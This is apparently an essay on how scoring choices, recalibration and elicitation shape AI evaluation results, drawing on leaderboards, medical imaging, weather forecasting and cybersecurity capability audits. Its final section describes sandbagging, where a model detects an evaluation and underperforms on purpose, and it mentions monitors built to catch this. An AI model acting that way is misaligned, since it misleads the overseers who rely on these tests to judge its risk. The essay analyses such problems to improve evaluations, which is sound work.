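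The second version of the trained models shows clearer signs of new skills. Its training data included 28,442 questions generated by the same code as a quarter of the test questions, but with different random seeds. On two types of test questions from that code, Gemma's ability score rose from 53.4 to 76.1 (counting traps) and from 79.3 to 96.7 (composite policy rules). Removing the generated questions from training lowered overall Capability by 1.8 points, so they explain only a small part of the total improvement.

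Whether to count the gain from the adapters depends on the purpose of the score. The gain matters to someone who wants to know the most that anyone could get from a model, as in tests for dangerous capabilities. A customer who will use the model without adapters won't get that gain.

### Did the evaluator choose the transform by its test score?

When an evaluator keeps the best-scoring of several transforms, part of the gain is luck. Suppose twelve extraction rules each have a true accuracy of 60%, and their errors are independent. On a test of 120 questions, the best-scoring rule will score, on average, 7 points above its true accuracy. On a test of 2,352 questions, the size of OpenDecisions, the difference is 1.6 points. Rules applied to the same replies make many of the same errors, so the real effect is usually smaller.

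Some choices are better than others for reasons besides luck, and finding the good ones takes labelled data. In *True Few-Shot Learning with Language Models*, Perez, Kiela and Cho (2021) measured how much this matters for prompts. At the time, researchers reported that models could learn a task from a handful of examples, but they had often used many more to choose the wording of the prompt. Perez and colleagues tested nine models, from 82 million to 175 billion parameters, on facts such as where Dante was born. For each kind of fact, they had about 12 prompts and five solved examples.

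One method chose a prompt using only five labelled examples. The model predicted each example after seeing the other four, and the prompt that gave the best predictions was kept. Accuracy was 5 to 7 points lower than with the best prompt, which was chosen by its score on other labelled questions. The method found the best prompt for the largest GPT-3 only 21% of the time, compared with 9% for a random choice. For most of the models, it had only about a 56% chance of beating the average prompt. A model whose prompt was chosen with extra labels often outperformed a larger model whose prompt was chosen with the five examples alone.

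The well-prompted model is that much better, and a user with the same prompt would benefit. But if choosing the prompt took more than five labeled examples, the score no longer describes what the model can do with five. Perez and colleagues say the fair comparison is with a method that trains on all the same labels. A prompt is a setting, not a transform, but the lesson applies to both.

A recent case is the choice by Geuter and colleagues to report the higher of each rival system's two scores on OpenDecisions.

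| System | Own probabilities | Fitted temperatures | Reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jev | 80.1 | 78.8 | 80.1 |
| deck31b | 78.1 | 81.3 | 81.3 |
| Torchcast-decision-12B | 75.6 | 78.4 | 78.4 |
| Gemma 4 31B, untrained | 72.9 | 79.6 | 79.6 |

Because the test is so large, luck adds little when each model gets the better of its two scores, but the choice does affect close comparisons. Untrained Gemma is slightly ahead of Jev if both get fitted temperatures and slightly behind if each gets its better score, and these differences are too small to show which model is better. Geuter and colleagues chose to use the better score because it favours their competitors, which makes their claim that the trained Gemma beats those systems more convincing. It is less helpful to someone choosing among the competitors, who would have to know in advance which ones to rescale.

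They also used OpenDecisions to choose parts of their training recipe, including how long to train, so they tested the results on other questions. On 231 public questions from the JevBench leaderboard, training raised Gemma's Capability from 73.4 to 82.2, about as much as on OpenDecisions. On seven other public datasets, its average accuracy fell from 88.4% to 88.2%. One of those datasets has only 56 questions, and the trained model got four fewer of them right. On the other six, training raised average accuracy by about one point. Luck in choosing a recipe therefore doesn't fully explain the gain on OpenDecisions, but the gain seems to be largely specific to tests of that type.

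### Does the gain survive a different scorer?

Some gains should disappear when the scorer changes, as the gain from Platt scaling does under AUROC. A gain is more suspicious when it depends on a scoring detail few users would care about, or on errors in the answer key.

*JEV-as-a-Judge* (2026) compared Jev with GPT-6 at deciding whether 240 answers were supported by the evidence provided. Jev initially scored 87.5% and GPT-6 scored 86.7%. People then reviewed disputed labels in the answer key. Of 26 answers where both models had disagreed with the key, the reviewers sided with the models on 24. After corrections to 28 labels, GPT-6 led by 98.3% to 95.8%. The ranking of the two models' probabilities also reversed, although the researchers had not rerun or recalibrated either model. The corrected key isn't perfect, since people checked only some of the labels, but the example shows that a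 small lead may disappear when the key is corrected.

The JevBench leaderboard counts a yes/no answer as wrong whenever the probability of "yes" is between 0.2 and 0.8, even if the more likely answer is right. The software that Geuter and colleagues released to run their models moves every such probability to 0.199 or 0.801, whichever is nearer. They ran several systems on OpenDecisions and scored the answers with both JevBench's rule and their own, which takes the more likely answer as the system's answer.

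| System | Own scorer | JevBench's scorer |
|---|---|---|
| Jeff-1.1-Large (their trained Gemma 4 31B) | 88.7 | 88.7 |
| StartLux-27B Instant | 88.5 | 83.1 |
| Jev | 80.1 | 73.8 |

Jeff-1.1-Large and StartLux are tied on one scorer, and Jeff-1.1-Large leads by 5.6 points on the other. That lead is therefore no evidence that it makes better decisions. Geuter and colleagues give no score for Jeff-1.1-Large without moving its probabilities, so we can't tell how much of the lead comes from that step. If its probabilities were already rarely between 0.2 and 0.8, the effect would be small. Some other systems, including Torchcast-decision-4B, also score the same on both scorers.

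The rule has a fair defence. Suppose a model assigns 60% to "yes" on each of 100 yes/no questions, and the answer is "yes" to 60 of them. JevBench's scorer gives the model no credit, although someone who had to answer every question would be right 60 times by following it. Moving the probabilities to 0.801 restores that credit. The adjustment uses information only about the scorer, not the questions, and never changes which answer the model rates as more likely.

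But users receive the changed probabilities too. In this example, the average Brier score worsens from 0.24 to 0.28, and a 51% answer becomes indistinguishable from a 79% one. Tang and Zheng note that systems often use a decision model's confidence to choose which cases to send to a person or a stronger model. If a company sent every case between 20% and 80% for review, no cases would be reviewed after this change.

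Because the rule runs on the developer's side, 0.801 is the raw output, and an evaluator who applies no transforms would still be scoring a transformed number. The Brier score or log loss would at least penalize the false confidence, which JevBench's rule for yes/no answers does not.

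## Comparing models when transforms differ

An evaluator who ranks models has to decide whether to adjust their outputs and, if so, whether to adjust them all in the same way. The evaluator can leave the outputs unchanged, apply one fixed transform to every model, fit the same kind of transform to each model separately, or let each developer submit whichever version of its model's outputs it thinks best.

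These policies can produce different rankings from the same answers. Suppose Models C and D each get 80% of their answers right, but C always states 80% confidence and D always states 94%. A temperature of 2 would lower C's stated confidence to 67% and D's to 80%.

| Policy | Brier score, C | Brier score, D | Question the score answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| No transform | 0.16 | 0.18 | Which model is better as delivered? |
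| Temperature of 2 for both | 0.18 | 0.16 | Which is better in software that adjusts every model alike? |
| A temperature fitted to each | 0.16 | 0.16 | Which is better after a user makes the same effort with each? |
| Each developer's own best | 0.16 | 0.16 or 0.18 | Which team supplies the better finished system? |

Applying the same temperature to every model favours whichever model needs that correction. Evaluators can also do this by accident, because averaging token scores works much like a shared temperature. In Rasmussen and Qin's tests, averaging reversed the order of two medical models. A shared transform makes most sense when every user will run the same software, such as a standard parser.

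With a fitted temperature, C and D tie, because neither model's confidence is related to whether its answers are right. Under the last policy, D's score depends on whether its developer corrected the overconfidence. That policy suits a buyer comparing finished products, but it also rewards developers for having more staff and more labelled data, so its scores are a weaker measure of the underlying models.

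### Fitting a temperature to every model first

Ashukha, Molchanov and colleagues (2020) argue for the third policy in *Pitfalls of In-Domain Uncertainty Estimation and Ensembling in Deep Learning*. They compared ways of building image-classification ensembles, which average the predictions of several networks. The usual measure was log-likelihood, which is log loss with the sign reversed. A network's temperature is a by-product of its training, and they warn that comparing networks at poorly chosen temperatures can "produce an arbitrary ranking of different methods".

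They therefore propose the calibrated log-likelihood, a model's log-likelihood after temperature scaling with its own best temperature, fitted to labelled data. The score measures the model and its temperature as one system.

Recalibration needs labelled data, but some standard image datasets have only a training set and a test set. Holding back training images would disadvantage a network compared with networks trained on all of them. Ashukha and colleagues instead use cross-fitting on the test set, a method they call test-time cross-validation. They average the results over five random splits into halves, so that the score depends less on any one split.

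Their clearest example involves test-time augmentation, in which each network in the ensemble sees a differently cropped or flipped copy of the image. On ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, augmentation reduced the error rate of a 50-network ensemble from 20.6% to 19.4%. But it made the raw log-likelihood worse, so an evaluator using that measure would have advised against it. After temperature scaling, augmentation reduced the ensemble's log loss from 0.788 to 0.739. It also reduced the scaled loss with ten networks, from 0.805 to 0.793, but raised it with five, from 0.823 to 0.855. Recalibration therefore doesn't always favour augmentation.

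Ashukha and colleagues traced the miscalibration to the very tight random crops that are standard for ImageNet. Milder crops avoided it, but the researchers say that tight crops followed by temperature scaling can perform much better. A developer therefore has a reason to choose mild crops if the evaluator scores raw log-likelihood, and tight crops if the evaluator recalibrates first.

Calibration also changed comparisons on smaller images. Several Bayesian methods, which represent uncertainty about a network's weights, had looked better than ordinary networks, but in most cases the ordinary networks matched them once every model had a fitted temperature. A drawback of the new measure is that it adds less information beyond accuracy. Log-likelihood's correlation with accuracy was above 0.86 before scaling and above 0.95 after it.

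Rescaling barely affects AUROC, but AUROC scores still aren't always comparable across models. Ashukha and colleagues point out that when AUROC measures how well confidence separates a model's right answers from its wrong ones, each model is scored on a different task, because the models get different questions right. Suppose a model answers 100 questions, getting 60 right with high confidence and 40 wrong with low confidence. Its AUROC is a perfect 1. If an improved version keeps the same confidence on each question but gets 20 of those 40 right, its accuracy rises from 60% to 80%, while its AUROC falls to 0.875. This objection doesn't apply to a benchmark like EDB-Bio, where the same hypotheses are true for every model.

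### A reversal in medical imaging

*A Controlled Audit of Architectural Complexity in Uncertainty-Aware Multi-Organ Ultrasound Classification* (Song, Sun and colleagues, 2026) shows how much the choice between raw and recalibrated outputs can matter when models are trained differently. Song, Sun and colleagues trained some networks with ordinary log loss and others with evidential deep learning, a method meant to make confidence reflect the strength of the evidence. They trained each design ten times and fitted a separate temperature to each network on images set aside for the purpose.

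The table gives the range of averages for each group of designs. Lower is better throughout.

| Images and measure | Evidential training | Ordinary training |
|---|---|---|
| 4,403 images: ECE, raw | 0.051–0.060 | 0.077–0.085 |
| 4,403 images: ECE, rescaled | 0.039–0.044 | 0.025–0.031 |
| 4,403 images: log loss, raw | 0.437–0.457 | 0.447–0.480 |
| 4,403 images: log loss, rescaled | 0.427–0.443 | 0.368–0.376 |
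| 16,520 images: ECE, raw | 0.048–0.057 | 0.017 |
| 16,520 images: ECE, rescaled | 0.013 | 0.009 |

On the smaller collection, evidential training looks better calibrated before temperature scaling, but ordinary training does once every network has been scaled. The reversal in ECE alone would be weak evidence, because ECE doesn't measure discrimination, but the ordinary networks also have much lower log loss after scaling. Their raw confidence was on a worse scale, but it was already better at separating right answers from wrong ones. Song and colleagues measured the error rate on the images that remain when a clinic refers the least confident cases to a specialist. Averaged over all possible referral rates, it was about 5% for ordinary training and 8% to 9% for evidential training.

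On the larger collection, ordinary training had the lower ECE even before recalibration, so the ranking did not reverse. The apparent advantage of evidential training therefore depended on both the dataset and the decision to score raw outputs.

The rescaled figures may be optimistic for a new hospital. The public image collections did not identify patients, so images of one person could be in both the fitting set and the test set. Song and colleagues also tested the most elaborate evidential design on breast images from the larger collection, using the temperatures they had fitted on the smaller one. The temperatures raised average ECE from 0.183 to 0.194.

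Temperature scaling also didn't settle which network to use. The ordinary network was worse than the more elaborate evidential one at recognizing that fetal scans were unlike anything in its training data, with an AUROC of 0.936 against 0.960. Song and colleagues chose the ordinary network with temperature scaling for familiar kinds of image, but warn that it can't safely replace the evidential network everywhere.

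### Scoring weather models by their potential

Weather forecasters have a similar problem when comparing models that forecast single numbers, such as a temperature of 21°C at noon tomorrow. Traditional models simulate the physics of the atmosphere, and newer ones are neural networks trained on past weather. Evaluators usually compare them by root mean squared error. This arguably favours the neural networks, because developers can train them to minimize squared error, whereas a physics simulation has no such target.

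Gneiting, Biegert and colleagues (2025), in *Probabilistic measures afford fair comparisons of AIWP and NWP model output*, propose giving every model the same recalibration before scoring it. Their method builds on the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS), which extends the Brier score from yes/no events to quantities:

$$\text{CRPS}(F, y) = \int_{-\infty}^{\infty} \big(F(x) - \mathbb{1}\{y \le x\}\big)^2\,dx$$

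F(x) is the forecast probability that the outcome will be x or less, and y is the actual outcome. At each threshold x, the expression inside the integral is a Brier score. The CRPS adds up these scores over all thresholds, and lower is better.

A forecast of 21°C has no probabilities, so the evaluator has to supply them:

1. Collect a model's forecasts and the actual outcomes over the evaluation period.
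2. Replace each forecast with a probability distribution, choosing the distributions that give the lowest average CRPS. A higher forecast must never get a lower distribution.
3. Report that lowest average, the potential CRPS.

The second step is isotonic regression extended to whole distributions. As with AUROC, only the order of the forecasts affects the score, so a model that gave temperatures in Fahrenheit when the outcomes were in Celsius would get the same score as if it had used Celsius.

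Gneiting and colleagues illustrate this with 10,000 simulated cases in which the outcome depends partly on a weather state and partly on chance. Four imaginary forecasters all know the state but report different forecasts.

| What the forecaster reports | Root mean squared error | Mean absolute error | Error for the 90th percentile | Potential CRPS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The state itself | 10.00 | 6.21 | 5.27 | 3.52 |
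| Mean outcome for that state | 7.58 | 5.09 | 2.58 | 3.52 |
| Median outcome | 7.75 | 5.00 | 3.08 | 3.52 |
| 90th percentile of outcomes | 12.46 | 9.79 | 1.43 | 3.52 |

Each of the last three forecasters scores best on the measure that favors its kind of forecast. The potential CRPS is the same for all four because any of these forecasts can be converted into any other without new information. If nobody told the forecasters which measure would be used, the differences between their error scores reflect their guesses about the measure more than their forecasting skill.

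The method fits its map on the same data it scores, which makes the models look better than they are. Gneiting and colleagues had about 730 forecasts per location, and the formula for coin flips gives a spurious improvement of only about 1% at that sample size. The real figure is probably higher because weather on successive days is related, but all the models benefit in the same way. The potential scores were also realistic. For the physics-based model, they closely tracked the actual CRPS of the European Centre's operational ensemble, a set of parallel simulations that gives probabilities. They were slightly better than the ensemble's scores one day ahead and worse at seven to ten days.

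The main comparison tested two neural networks, GraphCast and Pangu-Weather, against HRES, the high-resolution physics-based model of the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts, for 2020. All three started from the same estimate of current conditions. GraphCast had the best potential score for pressure, temperature and wind speed at every range from one to ten days. Pangu-Weather generally beat HRES on pressure and wind speed but did worse on temperature. Any strictly increasing recalibration leaves these scores unchanged, so GraphCast's lead can't come merely from reporting the mean, which training on squared error rewards.

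The temperature ranking was less certain when the models started from different estimates of current conditions. It then depended on which of two reconstructions of the weather the evaluators treated as the truth, and at many locations the difference from HRES was not statistically significant. Recalibrating every model in the same way doesn't remove unfairness caused by the inputs or the choice of reference data.

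Weather services statistically adjust the output of physics-based models before releasing it, so a neural network compared with raw HRES output is being compared with a forecast the public doesn't normally receive. Researchers have suggested comparing neural networks with adjusted physics-based forecasts instead. But as Gneiting and colleagues note, neural networks may improve with adjustment too, so a fair comparison of finished products would have to adjust both.

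### Record heat, cold and wind

Average performance may matter less to the public than performance in a heatwave or storm. But comparing models only on days when an extreme event happened is misleading, because a forecaster who predicts record heat every day will look excellent on days when a record falls. Statisticians call this the forecaster's dilemma. The usual potential CRPS doesn't resolve it, since it gives no special weight to extremes.

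Biegert, Allen and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Fair Comparisons of AI- and Physics-Based Weather Models for Extreme Events*, therefore developed a weighted version. They convert the forecasts to distributions as before but count only the part of the score above a threshold t:

$$\text{twCRPS}_t(F, y) = \int_t^{\infty} \big(F(z) - \mathbb{1}\{y \le z\}\big)^2\,dz$$

For record cold, they count the part below the threshold instead. The average still includes every day, so a forecast that gives a high probability to a record on an ordinary day gets a worse score.

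GraphCast beat HRES by this measure for every type of monthly record and at every range. On extremes above the 99th percentile of past weather, another neural network, FuXi, was best in 28.2% of comparisons across locations, variables and ranges, followed by GraphCast in 26.3% and HRES in 19.3%. Earlier in 2026, however, Zhang and colleagues found that HRES beat neural networks on record-breaking events.

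Biegert and colleagues think the main reason is that the two studies measured different things. A network trained on squared error tends to forecast something close to the average of the plausible outcomes, so it rarely forecasts a record. Suppose a town's record is 38°C. A model forecasts 36°C on 20 days, and eight of those days break the record. It forecasts lower temperatures on all other days, and none of them break it. The model never forecasts a record, but someone who knows how its past forecasts turned out can treat a forecast of 36°C as a 40% chance of one.

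They tested this explanation in parallel work on 2022, starting HRES and three neural networks from the same data. HRES did best on record-breaking events alone. Under the weighted potential score, it still did best at short ranges but not consistently at longer ones. The neural networks mostly erred by missing records, while HRES mostly raised false alarms. Most of the difference in rankings came from calibration. These results are good evidence for the explanation, though they also make GraphCast's clean sweep in 2020 look less general.

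Records are rare enough to make the method harder to apply. The 2020 data contain about 28,500 monthly record highs for temperature, spread over a third of the 29,040 locations, or about three per affected location. To see whether the potential scores were achievable, Biegert and colleagues fitted the maps on 2018 and 2019 data and applied them to 2020 forecasts from Pangu-Weather and HRES. The ranking stayed largely the same at the 1st and 99th percentiles, but the gap between potential and achieved scores generally widened at more extreme thresholds.

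A weather service that corrects forecasts using past errors should pay most attention to the potential score. But if an automatic system issues a heat warning only when the model's uncorrected forecast passes 38°C, the town in the example will get no warnings, however informative the forecasts are.

### Reasons to leave the outputs alone

Gneiting and colleagues call announcing the scoring rule in advance the "principally superior" procedure. They reserve potential scores for contests where the announcement would give some competitors an advantage over others. Contests involving physics-based weather models are an example, because developers can't simply retrain those models to suit the rule.

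A language model that states probabilities is making probabilistic forecasts, and Gneiting and colleagues say the choice of scoring rule matters much less for these, since every strictly proper rule rewards forecasts that are as informative as possible while remaining calibrated. An organizer who announces that the Brier score will decide a contest gives every developer the same target. A developer whose model is overconfident can fit a temperature before entering, and has little ground for complaint if they don't.

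This argument is stronger for a recurring benchmark than for a one-off study. A researcher who tests existing models on a new set of biology questions hasn't given the models' developers a chance to prepare. Users can still learn from the raw score what performance to expect, but it is a poor measure of how well the developers could have done if they had known about the test.

Recalibrating every model also removes the reward for good calibration. In the opening example, Model C's developer had matched its confidence to its accuracy, and the fitted temperature erased its lead over Model D. Calibration takes less work if one developer does it than if thousands of customers each collect labelled answers and do it themselves, which is a good reason for a public leaderboard to keep rewarding it. A leaderboard based only on potential scores would give full marks to a model that put its probabilities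 in the right order, even if they were all between 1% and 2%.

The remaining argument for scoring raw outputs is that users receive them unadjusted. This matters most for users with no labelled data of their own, since the breast image results show that a temperature fitted on another dataset can make calibration worse.

Ashukha and colleagues call temperature scaling "a must" for a fair evaluation. I think they are right for their purpose of finding the best ways to build ensembles, because a research conclusion shouldn't depend on a fault that one extra number can fix. But the requirement is too strong as a rule for choosing a product.

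### Which product the score describes

The claim that raw scores show what users receive also needs checking, because users of the same model don't all receive the same outputs. Wang and colleagues sent identical prompts to chatbot websites and APIs and found that the two rankings of systems were only roughly similar, with an average rank correlation of 0.52 across nine benchmarks.

The agreement depended on how far apart the systems' scores were. The correlation was 0.96 on a test of factual knowledge where scores ranged from about 12% to 63%, but only 0.11 on MMLU, where all seven systems scored between about 92% and 96%. A little noise can reorder scores this close, so some of the disagreement might have appeared even if Wang and colleagues had compared two runs of the API test. But people most often consult a leaderboard to choose between models when scores are close.

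Some systems from the same company changed order. On BBQ, a test of social bias, GPT-5.4 Thinking scored higher than GPT-5.3 Instant through the API (92.8% to 91.5%) but lower on the website (90.8% to 93.9%). The test used 200 questions, so neither lead is reliable. Larger differences between API and website scores are harder to dismiss. GPT-5.4 Thinking scored 19 points lower on the website on WinoGrande, and Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 28.4 points lower on the website in a test of whether a model takes the user's side regardless of who is in the right.

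An evaluator can't easily correct an API score to match the website. Wang and colleagues varied the sampling settings for four models on two benchmarks, and accuracy didn't change significantly in any of the eight trials. Varying the amount of reasoning changed accuracy significantly in only one of eight. Using the websites' circulated system prompts hardly narrowed the gap in accuracy, but it brought the consistency of repeated answers close to the websites' level.

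A score based on raw API outputs can still misrepresent how the model performs on its chat website. Recalibration can widen the mismatch, since chat users have no log-probabilities to rescale. To serve those users, an evaluator would do better to test the website than to debate which transform to apply to the API's output.

### Publishing both scores

Reporting both raw and recalibrated scores lets readers use whichever is relevant to them. Minderer, Djolonga and colleagues did this in their 2021 paper *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, which reports calibration errors for families of image classifiers with and without temperature scaling. They fitted the temperatures on 20% of ImageNet's validation images and scored the models on the other 80%.

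Before scaling, several model families overlapped because some of their models were overconfident or underconfident. After scaling, the families separated clearly, and within most of them the larger models had higher calibration error but made fewer mistakes. The newest designs were among the best calibrated both before and after scaling, so that conclusion is much more secure than it would be from either set of figures alone. Scaling also helped to rule out the amount of pretraining data as an explanation. The amount seemed not to matter for one small model, whose rescaled ECE was between 0.018 and 0.019 whether its developers had pretrained it on 1.3 million images or 300 million.

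Song and colleagues also recommend publishing both, because raw results describe the model's own confidence and rescaled results allow a comparison on equal terms. In their results on the smaller collection, the elaborate evidential design has a lower average log loss than the simple ordinary design on raw outputs (0.437 against 0.455), but a higher one after rescaling (0.427 against 0.376).

The gap between a model's two scores is a result in its own right. Here it is 0.010 for the evidential design and 0.079 for the ordinary one. A hospital that buys the ordinary design therefore has far more to gain from collecting labels and fitting a temperature. Someone choosing one design for many hospitals can also work out a break-even point. If a share q of the hospitals will fit a temperature, the average losses are 0.437 − 0.010q and 0.455 − 0.079q, which are equal when q is about 0.26. The ordinary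 design is the better choice if more than about a quarter of the hospitals will do it. (The raw difference of 0.018 is small compared with the variation between training runs, so the break-even point is very approximate.)

A poor model can have a small gap between its raw and recalibrated scores. A forecaster who always says 50% on a balanced test has no gap, because there is nothing to correct. The gap also depends on the family of recalibration maps, since a model whose forecasts are all too low can show almost no gap with temperature scaling and a large one with Platt scaling. A leaderboard should therefore never rank models by the gap, and should state which map it used.

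The gap can also be negative, as it was for the breast images. This is a useful warning that the fitting data doesn't resemble the test data, and a customer whose data also differs from the fitting data could have the same problem. Evaluators who report only the better of the two scores would hide that warning.

The main danger of publishing two scores is that a developer will advertise whichever one ranks its model first. The evaluator can limit this by naming the main score in advance. Song and colleagues made rescaled log loss one of their criteria and capped the acceptable increase at 0.02 before they looked at the results on the second collection. They also published the raw figures, which could not change the decision.

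The evaluator should also publish the fitted temperatures, so that readers can apply them to a sample of their own cases and see which of the two scores is closer to what they will get.

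## What this means for safety-relevant figures

Scores used in safety decisions go through the same transforms as leaderboard scores, but whether an error makes them too high or too low can matter more. A dangerous-capability test, such as one for skill at cyberattacks, is meant to measure the most that anyone could get out of a model. A rate of harmful or false output describes what people receive from the system they use. A calibration figure shows how far they can trust the model's stated confidence.

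| Figure | Costly mistake | Reasonable use of a transform |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capability | Missing an ability that somebody could use | Crediting ability that the scorer overlooked |
| Rate of harmful or false output | Hiding failures that users will meet | Correcting the grader's errors, while leaving the output alone |
| Calibration | Presenting the evaluator's correction as a property of the model | Showing how much of the error a user could remove |

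### Rates and calibration describe what users receive

Suppose a chatbot gives harmful instructions in reply to 2% of dangerous requests. An evaluator who sends each request five times and records the majority verdict would report a rate below 0.01%, if the attempts are independent. But users see one reply at a time, so they still get harmful instructions for 2% of dangerous requests, and someone who asks five times has a 9.6% chance of getting them at least once. Majority voting can be a good way to find out what a model knows, but here it removes the failures that the test is supposed to count, unless the product also takes a vote before it replies.

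An average can hide failures too. If a system gives harmful replies to 10% of requests on one subject and to none on nine others, its average rate across all ten is only 1%. *Best Practice* (2026), guidance from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of government AI institutes, therefore suggests using worst-case statistics to assess risk and mean accuracy to assess typical performance.

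Calibration figures are misleading when the correction is applied only in the evaluation. Suppose a hospital checks a model's answers by hand only when its confidence is below 90%. The model states 95% confidence on 10,000 answers, but only 70% of them are right, so the hospital expects 500 unchecked errors and gets 3,000. If the hospital's software lowered the 95% to 70%, staff would check all 10,000 answers and patients would be safer. If only the evaluator made that correction, the model would look safer but the 3,000 errors would still go unchecked. Likewise, a laboratory with no labelled results to recalibrate with should plan for GPT-5.6-Sol's raw calibration error on the biology benchmark EDB-Bio, not the much lower rescaled one.

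### A cybersecurity audit

For dangerous capabilities, the greater worry is that a scorer will miss what the model can do. Berriche and colleagues ran ten models on 48,662 questions from eight cybersecurity benchmarks. On one of them, RedSage-Bench, a model specialized for security work called Primus-Merged scored 0.3% under exact match and 80.0% under prefix match. Exact match requires the whole reply to equal the answer key, while prefix match checks only how the reply begins, so "B, because the log shows a failed login" would fail exact match but pass prefix match if the key is "B". Both scores came from the same replies, and RedSage-Bench has no stated main metric.

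Guessing among four options would score about 25%, so most of the 80.0% must reflect knowledge visible in the replies. The 0.3% should also have made an evaluator suspicious, since a model that knew nothing about security would normally score higher.

GPT-5.4 also scored 0.3% on a benchmark called SecEval, but for a different reason. SecEval limits replies to five tokens, but the service hosting the model accepts no limit below 16, so every request failed. The scorer then searched the error messages for answers and found a few letters that happened to match the answer key. With a limit of 16 tokens, GPT-5.4 scored 81.4%. No transform could have recovered that score from the original log, because the model had never answered.

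Sometimes neither of two reasonable scoring methods captures the full ability of every model. On RedSage-Bench, Gemma-4 scored 45.7% when Berriche and colleagues extracted its written answers and 86.6% when they compared the probabilities of the options. Qwen3.6 scored 85.9% on written answers and 59.2% on probabilities, so it leads by 40 points with the first method and trails by 27 with the second. An evaluator looking for an upper bound can take each model's higher score, which puts the two models within a point of each other. Because the benchmark has 30,000 questions, choosing the higher score hardly inflates the result by chance.

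These benchmarks are only indirect evidence about dangerous capabilities. In four of the eight, more than 95% of the questions test knowledge, and someone who can name an attack can't necessarily carry it out. In addition, Berriche and colleagues studied only cybersecurity, though a token limit or a strict pattern could cause the same problem in a test of biology.

### Refusals and unreadable answers

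Refusals are common in dangerous-capability tests, and how an evaluator counts them can change the result a lot. Suppose that on a 200-question test, a model gets 60 right and 80 wrong, refuses 40, and gives 20 answers that the extractor can't read.

| Treatment of the 60 missing answers | Calculation | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Count them all as wrong | 60/200 | 30% |
| Leave out the refusals | 60/160 | 37.5% |
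| Leave out refusals and unreadable answers | 60/140 | 43% |
| Count them all as right | 120/200 | 60% |

The 30% measures how much correct help a user of this system gets. An evaluator who leaves out the missing answers assumes that the model would have done as well on those questions as on the rest. That is doubtful if the model's safeguards block the most dangerous questions, which may also be the hardest.

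Finding the missing answers is usually better than choosing a denominator. Suppose a person reads the 20 unreadable replies and finds 12 right answers, which raises the score to 36%. The evaluator then gives the 40 refused questions to a version of the model without safeguards, which gets 24 right. The combined score is 96/200, or 48%. Running the whole test on that version would be cleaner, since removing the safeguards could change other answers too.

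AthenaBench, another of the eight benchmarks in the audit, is an extreme case of dropped answers. It asks models to rate the severity of software flaws, and its scoring code ignores any rating it can't parse. When Berriche and colleagues counted those ratings and gave them the maximum penalty, scores fell by up to 85.4 points, with a median fall of 55.9 points among the nine affected models. Since scores run from 0% to 100%, a 55.9-point fall is possible only if at least 55.9% of a model's ratings were unreadable. A security team that saw only the original scores would not have known that the models so often failed to give a usable rating.

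Giving an unreadable rating the maximum penalty treats it as the worst possible mistake, but in practice someone would probably notice it and rate the flaw by hand. A readable rating that marks a critical flaw as harmless could do more damage. The team would learn most from reporting the share of readable ratings and their average error separately.

Both ways of counting can be far off. Gemma-4 gave only two readable replies in 1,000, so its accuracy was 100% if unreadable replies were excluded and 0.2% if they were counted as wrong. When Berriche and colleagues reran the task with a standard prompt, settings and scorer, it scored 70.9%.

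The choice of denominator can reverse a comparison of two models' rates of false statements. Suppose Model E answers 100 of 200 questions, getting 20 wrong, and declines the other 100, while Model F answers all 200 and gets 30 wrong. E makes false statements on 10% of the questions and F on 15%, but 20% of E's answers are false, compared with 15% of F's. The rate per question is suited to counting the errors that reach the public, while the rate per answer is suited to a reader deciding whether to believe an answer.

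### What elicitation adds and what evaluators must disclose

Elicitation is the evaluator's effort to bring out a model's full ability with better prompts, tools or fine-tuning. It produces a different output, whereas a transform changes an existing one. Both raise the question of whether the score measures the model's ability or the evaluator's.

The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI specifies how developers should elicit the capabilities of the riskiest models. According to the text of its safety chapter on artificialintelligenceact.eu, developers who sign the code must at least match the elicitation skills of the people who might misuse the model in the risk scenario being evaluated. They must also test the model with tools and software that match what it is likely to have in normal use. Their evaluation teams should get access to the version with the fewest safeguards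 and, where appropriate, to its logits, as well as enough engineering support to find software bugs and refusals that make capability estimates too low.

An extractor that rejects right answers makes a model look less capable than it is, so fixing it is close to a duty in a safety evaluation, even though it is optional on a leaderboard. But evaluators shouldn't credit a model with improvements that a misuser couldn't make. A criminal group might be able to fine-tune a model, but it wouldn't have the answer key, so evaluators shouldn't use the key to adjust the model's outputs before scoring them.

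This matters when a score gives credit for the best of several attempts, as pass@k does. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) notes that Anthropic reported pass@5 results in its weapons-related tests of Claude Sonnet 4.5. If each attempt independently has a 20% chance of success, pass@5 is 67%. That is a fair estimate for an attacker who can try five exploits and see which one works, but it is too high for someone with five laboratory protocols who can't tell which one is good without carrying them out.

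Low scores can also reduce the scrutiny a model gets. Under the Code, a developer can skip independent external evaluation if the model is "similarly safe or safer" than one already assessed. One condition is that the model scores no higher, within a negligible margin, on a set of lightweight benchmarks. A faulty extractor could help a model meet that condition by lowering its score, and the developer has little incentive to look for such a bug. The bug would not be enough by itself, because the Code also requires rigorous testing, a safety margin for measurement error, and no other reason to think the risk has risen.

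Elicitation can also make a model look too capable if the evaluator keeps adjusting the prompt to fit the test questions. The International Network calls tuning on the questions used for the reported score one of the most common and consequential mistakes. It suggests using two to five questions for exploration, 70–80% of the set for tuning, and the remaining 20–30% only for the final score. This makes the final score imprecise on a small test. With 200 questions, about 50 would be left for the final score, and a result of 60% would have a margin of error of about 14 points. The Network describes the percentages as a rule of thumb and says the absolute number of questions matters more.

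The same guidance asks evaluators to record every setting they tried, how each change affected the results, and why they chose the final configuration. They should also state the reasoning effort, the company that served the model, whether safeguards were on, and how they tried to bypass them. The EU Code requires developers to keep detailed descriptions of their evaluations for at least ten years after putting a model on the market. But the public may see only a summary, with sensitive passages removed, so most outsiders can't tell how much of a score came from elicitation.

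Even a well-elicited score is only the best result anyone has obtained so far, and another team with a better prompt might get more out of the same model. The UK's AI Security Institute describes elicitation as partly a craft and says that current methods are often inconsistent and transfer poorly between models and tasks. A dangerous-capability test can therefore establish only a lower bound on what a model can do, even though evaluators run it to find the upper bound.

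### Models that hold back

The gap between that lower bound and the model's real ability could be especially large if the model underperforms on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. The EU Code's definition of deception includes detecting an evaluation and then underperforming. METR, which tests AI models for dangerous abilities, warns in its *February 2026 progress report* (2026) that capable models may hold back, and says it has improved its automated monitors for catching this.

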